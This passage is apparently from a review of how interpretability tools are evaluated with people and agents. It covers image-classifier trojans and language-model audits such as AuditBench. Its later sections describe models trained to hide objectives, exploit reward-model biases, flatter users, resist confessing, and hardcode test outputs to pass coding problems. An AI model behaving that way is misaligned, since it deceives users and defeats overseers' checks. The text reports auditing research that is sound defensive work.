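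MACO's study had no group that saw natural photographs, which are a strong alternative to generated images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020) asked people which of two new images would strongly activate a feature map. People were right 82% of the time when guided by images generated with the older method, compared with 50% for guessing. They did significantly better when guided by natural images that strongly activated the feature map.

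The advantage of natural images held for experts and lay people, in most layers, and for hand-picked and randomly chosen feature maps. It also held when people saw only one reference image, and accuracy with generated images then fell to 65%. People were faster and more confident with natural images. Speed is at best an indirect measure of workload, but the difference suggests that generated images took more effort to interpret.

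Given these results, a display such as Lens, which shows both natural crops and MACO images, should be tested against the same crops alone. If people learned everything they needed from the crops, the MACO images would add only reading time. The images could still help people separate a real feature from its usual surroundings, such as the saucer in the espresso example, but this needs a test in which the surroundings change.

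A later experiment revealed a weakness in the two-choice task. People see images that activate the feature strongly and images that hardly activate it, and they may answer by elimination. If the weak examples all show corn, for instance, people can guess that a new picture of corn is probably the wrong answer without knowing what the feature detects.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how well people do when the strongly activating images are replaced with ones from the middle of the ranking. These images carry almost no information about the feature, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 people). In an earlier study with intact examples, the ResNet had looked more interpretable, with people right 83% of the time compared with 80% for the transformer. But the order reverses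 when each score is compared with the model's own baseline, because accuracy was about 23 points above baseline for the ResNet and 27 for the transformer.

Natural pictures with weak activations may also make elimination easier than generated ones do, since people can see at once that the natural ones show corn. This could explain some of the advantage that Borowski and colleagues found. The "no explanation" cell needs measuring because its value can differ from the theoretical 50% and vary between networks.

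The matching test for ConEx, which builds heatmaps from named concepts, has a similar problem. Elisha and colleagues let participants choose up to three of the five sets of examples, or none. The 20% chance level therefore applies only to people who chose one set. Someone who chose three at random would include the right one 60% of the time. The comparison with ACE is more reliable than the comparison with chance, as long as people chose about as many sets for both methods.

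### Attribution followed by steering

Explanations can also be combined with a tool for changing the network. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, added activation steering to a web version of SemanticLens. A sparse autoencoder splits CLIP's representation of a picture into components. The tool ranks them by activation times gradient and shows a description and example images for each. The user can then select a component and move a slider $m$ between −1 and 1, which changes the component's activation from $a$ to

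$$a' = a(1+m).$$

A setting of −1 turns the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its activation. The tool then shows how the prediction changes.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used it in sessions of about 40 minutes. In the first task, words written on a picture made CLIP misclassify it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job to one of lower status. For each task, participants first had only the attributions, examples and descriptions. Once they had a hypothesis or were stuck, the experimenters switched on the sliders.

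| | Written words | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The 100% correction rate doesn't measure what steering added to attribution, because people couldn't correct anything without the sliders. A fairer measure would be whether they named the right cause, which they could do with either tool. A perfect score also can't show differences, and people could easily guess both faults from the pictures. One participant asked for a case that they "genuinely could not figure out on their own".

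The study lacks a condition with no explanation and one with steering alone. A steering-only group could use the same sliders in a random order, without the attribution scores. Such a group might do quite well, since one participant corrected the first error on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or identifying the component. Correcting a prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood the cause of the error.

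The interviews are more informative about how people reasoned. With attribution alone, all eight participants looked for components that seemed connected with the prediction. With the sliders, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis first. Steering always came second, so practice may also have contributed to this difference, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The two tasks were also always done in the same order, which may be one reason the second took fewer attempts.

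The attributions may also have influenced how participants used the sliders. Seven of the eight switched off suspicious components, and only two strengthened components that supported the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the tool encouraged this because it ranked components by their contribution to the wrong answer. If so, the steering result depends partly on the attribution method, and participants might not notice a fault caused by missing evidence.

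Even experts can misunderstand such a tool. Only one of the eight understood that the slider multiplied an activation, while most of the others thought it changed the network's weights or retrained it. Seven found the example images valuable, and four found the written descriptions confusing.

### Trust, confidence and workload

Explanations that seem to confirm one another could make people trust a network too much. The steering interviews offer some evidence against this. During the attribution phase, two participants expressed strong trust because the explanations looked plausible. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded, and three said it depended on further checks, such as results for a whole test set. Five mentioned limits to their own causal claims without being asked. But the participants were specialists talking to researchers, and nobody compared their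 trust with how reliable the model was.

The experiments in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* did compare confidence with performance. Their 377 participants studied features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. Everyone saw the same combination for each feature: a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active in them. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table also shows how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed, as measured by a language model.

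| Network | Pointing score (50 = chance) | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

(The two supervised networks learned from labelled pictures. The others are foundation models, trained for general use on broader tasks.)

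People were most confident about DINOv2, the network for which they pointed least accurately and agreed with each other least. The confidence ratings span only 0.3 points, so this isn't a large error, but confidence clearly didn't indicate which network people understood, even though they saw three kinds of evidence together. A group that saw only the nine photographs could have shown whether the generated image and the heatmaps improved accuracy or only raised confidence.

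Explanations can also improve accuracy while adding to users' workload. Labarta and colleagues cite a proposal to measure workload alongside trust and behaviour, but did not measure it. They know of two earlier user studies of steering. In one, 12 people answered questions about the usability of a tool for exploring language models. In the other, 190 people rated the emotion in steered text, and the researchers found that steering too strongly made the text less coherent. Neither study shows how much effort it takes to read several explanations together. Researchers could record the time per answer and a workload rating in all four cells. If concepts and maps together raised accuracy by 2 points but doubled the reading time, many users would be better off with concepts alone.

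### The case for measuring understanding

Colin, Oliver and Serre want researchers to start comparing models instead of methods. One line of work would compare what different models represent and compute. The other, which they consider harder and largely neglected, would test whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. They argue that such understanding "can only be measured, not inferred", and that the people tested should be the independent evaluators whose judgement certification depends on, not experts who confirm what they already expect.

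The results for the six transformers support this. The supervised ViT-B was easier to understand than any of the four foundation models, although three of those were more accurate on ImageNet. The quality of the dictionary didn't reliably predict how easy a model was to understand either. SigLIP's autoencoder reconstructed 90% of the variance in its activations and ViT-B's only 72%, but people pointed to ViT-B's features far more accurately. The choice of units also matters. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with dictionary features in tests with people and showed that relying on neurons can hide differences between models, because neurons mix unrelated patterns to a different extent in each.

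Six models are too few to support the claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated. With so few, the researchers calculate that a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation was −0.48 between pointing accuracy and ImageNet accuracy, and −0.77 between the plausibility of people's descriptions and performance at segmenting images. As with MACO's mask, the lack of a significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. These correlations could be due to chance, or more capable models could tend to be harder to understand.

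A score for understanding also depends on how experimenters calculate it. The pointing task compares each click with a RISE heatmap of the new photograph, which estimates where the feature was active. If the clicked pixel ranks at a share $p$ of the way up the heatmap's values, and the average value ranks at $p_\mu$, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

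A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, which the researchers define as chance. For a feature concentrated in a small area, the average might rank at 0.8, because a few very high values pull it up. A click on a pixel that ranks at 0.9 then scores 0.75. For a more spread-out feature whose average ranks at 0.5, a click on a pixel of the same rank scores 0.9.

A truly random click would score $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The score is therefore biased against concentrated features, which makes one of the study's main findings more convincing: networks with more concentrated features got higher scores.

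A more serious concern is that RISE produced both the heatmaps people learned from and the ones used to grade their answers. If RISE tended to highlight the middle of the main object, people could learn to click there and score well without understanding the feature. The researchers therefore graded the same clicks with a second attribution method, HSIC. All scores fell by 6 to 14 points, though both supervised networks remained above DINOv2 and SigLIP. The overall order was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but ViT-S, the smaller supervised network, dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP, so its ranking against those two depends on which attribution method is used for grading.

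People are also expensive to recruit. Colin and colleagues analysed 228 participants for the pointing task alone, about 40 per network, and adding the missing cells would multiply that number. *ConSim* (Poché et al., 2025) uses language models in place of people, which makes it cheap to test many versions of an explanation. The language model receives concept-based explanations of a classifier and has to predict the classifier's answers.

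*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) replicates and extends this approach, and finds that the language models can bypass the explanations. A language model that can do the classifier's task may predict most answers correctly without using the concepts. Adding heatmaps to the concepts would then appear to have no effect, even if the heatmaps would have helped a person who needed them. The paper therefore looks for ways to make the language models depend on the explanations.

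## Tests of combined tools on models with planted faults

With an ordinary network, researchers have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. If a heatmap and a concept score both point to the lawn in a photograph of a Labrador, nobody can look up whether the lawn determined the label. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a fault. For example, they might train a classifier to label any picture that contains a fork "cicada", then give it to people who don't know about the fault and record whether an explanation leads them to the fork.

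Tests with planted faults do not reward an explanation for being plausible. If the planted fault involves forks, an explanation that never mentions them is wrong. These tests are also closer to the practical job of finding unknown faults than tests that ask people to predict a classifier's answers. But training tends to make a planted fault an unusually strong association, so it may be easier to find than a natural one. The tests also give a tool no credit for finding a genuine fault other than the planted one.

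### Counting the faults that tools share

Suppose experimenters plant ten faults, and people find six of them with tool A and six with tool B. The number found with at least one tool depends on how many they find with both.

| Found with both A and B | Found with A only | Found with B only | Found with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The lists must share at least two faults, because they contain twelve entries in total and there are only ten faults. If the tools succeeded independently, the expected overlap would be 3.6 faults, and the expected number of distinct faults found would be 8.4.

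None of these totals shows synergy, not even 10, because someone could get the same result by using the tools separately and merging the lists. Adding the separate gains would predict 12 faults, more than the 10 that exist, so a count alone can't show synergy here. Showing synergy requires a fault that people miss with A alone and with B alone but find with both.

If tools succeed only some of the time, using them together should also be compared with using them in separate attempts. If A and B each reveal a certain fault in 20% of attempts, two independent attempts, one with each tool, will reveal it 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. Using both tools in one attempt shows synergy only if it reveals the fault more often than that.

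### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50. Each was a trojan, an association between a trigger in the image and a label chosen in advance. To plant them, they altered or relabelled about one in 3,000 training images for each patch or style trigger and one in 1,500 for each natural object trigger. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

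| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image pasted into the picture | A smiley makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole picture | Jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch. This made the test easier than a real search, since someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have such pictures. They correlated each heatmap with the patch's true position and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

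Feature synthesis generates images, or patches to paste into images, that push the network towards a chosen label, without needing pictures of the trigger. Feature visualisation is one form of it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones on 1,000 people, divided into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten images per trojan from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people identified fewer than half of the triggers.

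Two of the nine methods used attribution and then feature visualisation. The researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the penultimate layer, picked the ten that most increased the network's output for the target label, and generated an image for each. These images helped people less than images generated directly for the label's output unit. The researchers suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that images of separate neurons contain distracting features. A concept dictionary might capture such a pattern as a single direction, but none of the nine methods used one.

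SNAFUE, one of the new methods, uses a different chain of tools and did better, placing among the most helpful methods in the survey. It first generates patches that fool the network, then searches 265,457 natural image patches for those that produce the most similar activations. It tests the 300 closest and keeps the ten that fool the network best. On another network, it found working natural patches for all nine previously published attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, including three from the activation atlas article.

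The tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together and had the highest average score, but not by a statistically significant margin. They also saw nine times as many images as any other group. A fairer comparison would have given another group 90 images from the best single method.

The researchers report that different methods worked for different trojans in ways that were hard to predict, so the methods' lists of faults overlapped only partly. This is weak evidence that several methods together find more faults than any one of them alone, though no method worked for the style trojans. The researchers don't name any trojan that people could identify only from the combined display, so the survey provides no evidence that viewing the methods together reveals faults that each would miss separately.

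### Four secret trojans

The network also contained four secret trojans, which became part of a competition described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). For the 12 published trojans, entrants aimed to beat the best earlier method, which had helped people identify 49% of the triggers. Yun and colleagues set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, but style trojans remained unsolved.

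For the secret trojans, entrants could use any means they liked to guess the trigger.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Prototype Generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| FEUD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualisation that generates varied images of a class. FEUD combines several tools. It generates a trigger, describes it in words with CLIP, and uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly. Each of these two entries found three of the four triggers, and together they found all four. Adding either to TextCAVs would not have found any more triggers.

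Merging the guesses also works only if the user can tell which are right. For the fourth trojan, Prototype Generation led to the guess "Christmas tree" and FEUD to "potted plant". To choose between them, the user would have to put each object into pictures and see which one makes the network output "punching bag". This test is easy to run, but the potted plant triggered the fault only 40% of the time, so the user would need more than one picture.

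TextCAVs combines named concepts with attribution. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then calculates the same sensitivity as TCAV. According to *TextCAVs* (2024), the method came third in the competition. To find trojans automatically, it looks for concepts that matter to the faulty network but not to a normal ResNet-50. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the faulty network with a clean one. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually has no clean copy, so the two perfect scores may not carry over.

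The table covers only four trojans and five entries, too few to rank the methods reliably, and the results partly reflect the entrants' skill. Casper and colleagues say that groups of methods tend to do better than any single one, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant in the 2023 survey they cite.

### MAIA, an agent that chooses its tools

People in the survey received all the images at once. An agent can instead look at one tool's output and then decide what to try next. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built such an agent, called MAIA, from GPT-4V, a model that processes both text and pictures. MAIA writes short programs that run experiments on a neuron or a class score. The programs can do four main things:

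- find the 15 real images that activate the neuron most
- generate new images from a written description
- edit an image, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt
- ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe what some images have in common.

If the images that most strongly activate a neuron all show bow ties, MAIA could generate images of a dog and a child each wearing one, then remove the bow ties and compare the neuron's activations. MAIA generates these images from text descriptions, so they test an existing hypothesis, whereas feature visualisation creates images by optimisation and can suggest a new one.

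Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector so that the correct description of each would be known. Some responded to a single concept, such as stripes, others to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the true one. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's 53% of the time, and to that of MILAN, which labels top examples in a single pass, 73% of the time.

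The researchers also tested MAIA with some of its tools removed. It did worse with only real images or only generated images than with both. The two kinds of image therefore complement each other in MAIA, but the ablation can't show synergy because it didn't test MAIA without either. Replacing the image generator with a better one also improved the results, which suggests that the quality of the tools was limiting MAIA's performance.

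In another test, a network had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by the background of the picture, and the test pictures paired breeds with different backgrounds from those in training. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each set of neurons.

| Neurons used | Accuracy on the new pairings |
|---|---|
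| Original network, all 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 candidates | 77.9% |
| 22 at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The statistical method did better than MAIA, at 86.5%, when it could use data with balanced breeds and backgrounds, which MAIA did not have. MAIA's improvement was on pictures where the shortcut no longer worked, which is good evidence that its experiments separated dogs from backgrounds.

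MAIA still needs human supervision. The image tools sometimes don't follow its instructions, and it can draw conclusions from too few images or favour evidence that supports its existing hypothesis. The researchers also warn that a model may have faults even if MAIA finds none.

### SAIA and later agents

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses hasty conclusions by requiring its agent, SAIA, to test its conclusion before finishing. For example, if SAIA concludes that a classifier relies on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, it generates images of teddy bears in and out of such settings and checks whether the scores differ as predicted. If they don't, it starts another round, using the failed predictions as evidence. In this case, it found that direct contact with a child raised the score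 more than the setting did.

The benchmark has 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as a bird detector whose score drops unless the bird is on a beach. Li and colleagues gave MAIA the same tools and language model as SAIA. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than MAIA's did, and also beat the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, so the gain came from how SAIA checked its conclusions, not from additional tools or attempts. When the reliance was strong, a language model that compared the conclusions with the true faults preferred SAIA's only about 60% of the time.

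The difference was larger for ten models with two planted attributes. Five needed both attributes, for example a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both in four of the five, and MAIA in none. In the other five, where either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one model, and MAIA again in none. Once an agent has found one sufficient attribute, its predictions come true and little prompts it to look for another. An agent could also stop early after its first tool gives a satisfactory answer.

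In SAIA, one tool can also make up for another's failure. In one experiment, the researchers replaced half of the requests to the image generator with empty prompts, so it returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and sometimes switched to editing real photographs instead.

Another experiment used a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. SAIA needed more rounds to find this fault when the image generator was biased towards drawing men. If nearly every generated person with a tie is a man, the pictures include too few women with ties to reveal the fault.

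Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to ordinary models and found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. No one had planted this fault, so the photographs are a useful check, although those with and without crosswalks may differ in other ways.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label the concepts of a sparse autoencoder, with up to 25 rounds of experiments. For language models, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates one program for extracting autoencoder features and another for explaining them.

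*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds a useful control in which a system receives the results of all available tools at once and has to interpret them in a single pass. If an agent does no better than this system, its advantage comes from having several tools rather than from choosing among them.

### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault in a language model and had teams look for it. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the experiment. One team trained the model to exploit known biases of a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

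Three of the four teams succeeded. The team without access to the training data failed, and the Google DeepMind paper concludes that success depended heavily on this access. This is plausible, but only one team lacked the data, and it may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky. The result also doesn't separate the contribution of the interpretability tools from that of the data. Testing this would require several teams with only the tools and several with only the data. This would be expensive with human teams, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

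### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an agent, which can start again from scratch as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it. Within each pair, one model learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers, and the other also had training that penalised confessions.

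The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model it is investigating, and each configuration adds one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any matches the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model in each configuration.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
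| Chat and prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Honesty steering changes the model's activations to push it towards honest answers. Petri is an automated tester, and the agent could read records of Petri's earlier conversations with the model. Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes up to 100 prompts at once.

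Part of the scaffolded tools' advantage may come from the number of answers they return. The tools' output doesn't count toward the 25,000-token limit, so an agent can get 100 answers from one request while using few of its tokens. A comparison with equal numbers of answers would show how much the choice of prompts matters.

The five tools that analyse the model's internals were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and imitated evasive answers, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models whose training had penalised confessions. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

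The autoencoder tool also lacked an attribution step. It listed the features with the highest activations on 50 fixed prompts, so it couldn't show which features affected the answers. Its dictionary came from the original Llama model, so it might not have contained a direction for what the fault-planting training had added.

### When a second tool helps and when it gets in the way

The autoencoder clearly helped in one case, a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the autoencoder's features. Some of these features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about particular policies until the bias became apparent. The agent used the features to find a topic and chat to test it, as one would expect if the tools were synergistic, but proving synergy would take a comparable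 result for the features alone. Other tools helped even more in this case, with 14 successes for activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and 15 each for scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools without the chat by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a tool's outputs in a single prompt and asking for ten guesses. Some tools that did well in this test did not improve the agent's performance, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap.

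Agents often don't use the tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also tended to use prefilling to start answers with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent from better approaches. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

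Finally, an agent may have the right evidence without forming the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder's features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

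Sheshadri and colleagues think the way a tool presents its results may matter less as agents become more capable. Each configuration added only one tool to the chat, so the benchmark hasn't yet tested whether, for example, an autoencoder and scaffolded text completion would together reveal a behaviour that the agent misses with either one alone. But its results for Petri show that two approaches can find different faults and still combine badly.

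| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

On animal welfare, the agent with both tools had 23 fewer successes than the 60 achieved with chat alone, although it could in principle have done everything that the agent with chat alone did. Running one investigation with Petri and one without, then pooling their guesses, would avoid much of this loss. If runs succeeded independently at the rates in the table, at least one of the two would find the first behaviour 74% of the time and the second 97% of the time. Two runs with chat alone would find them 46% and almost 100% of the time. However, pooling two runs doubles the number of guesses, so someone would have to spend more time checking them.
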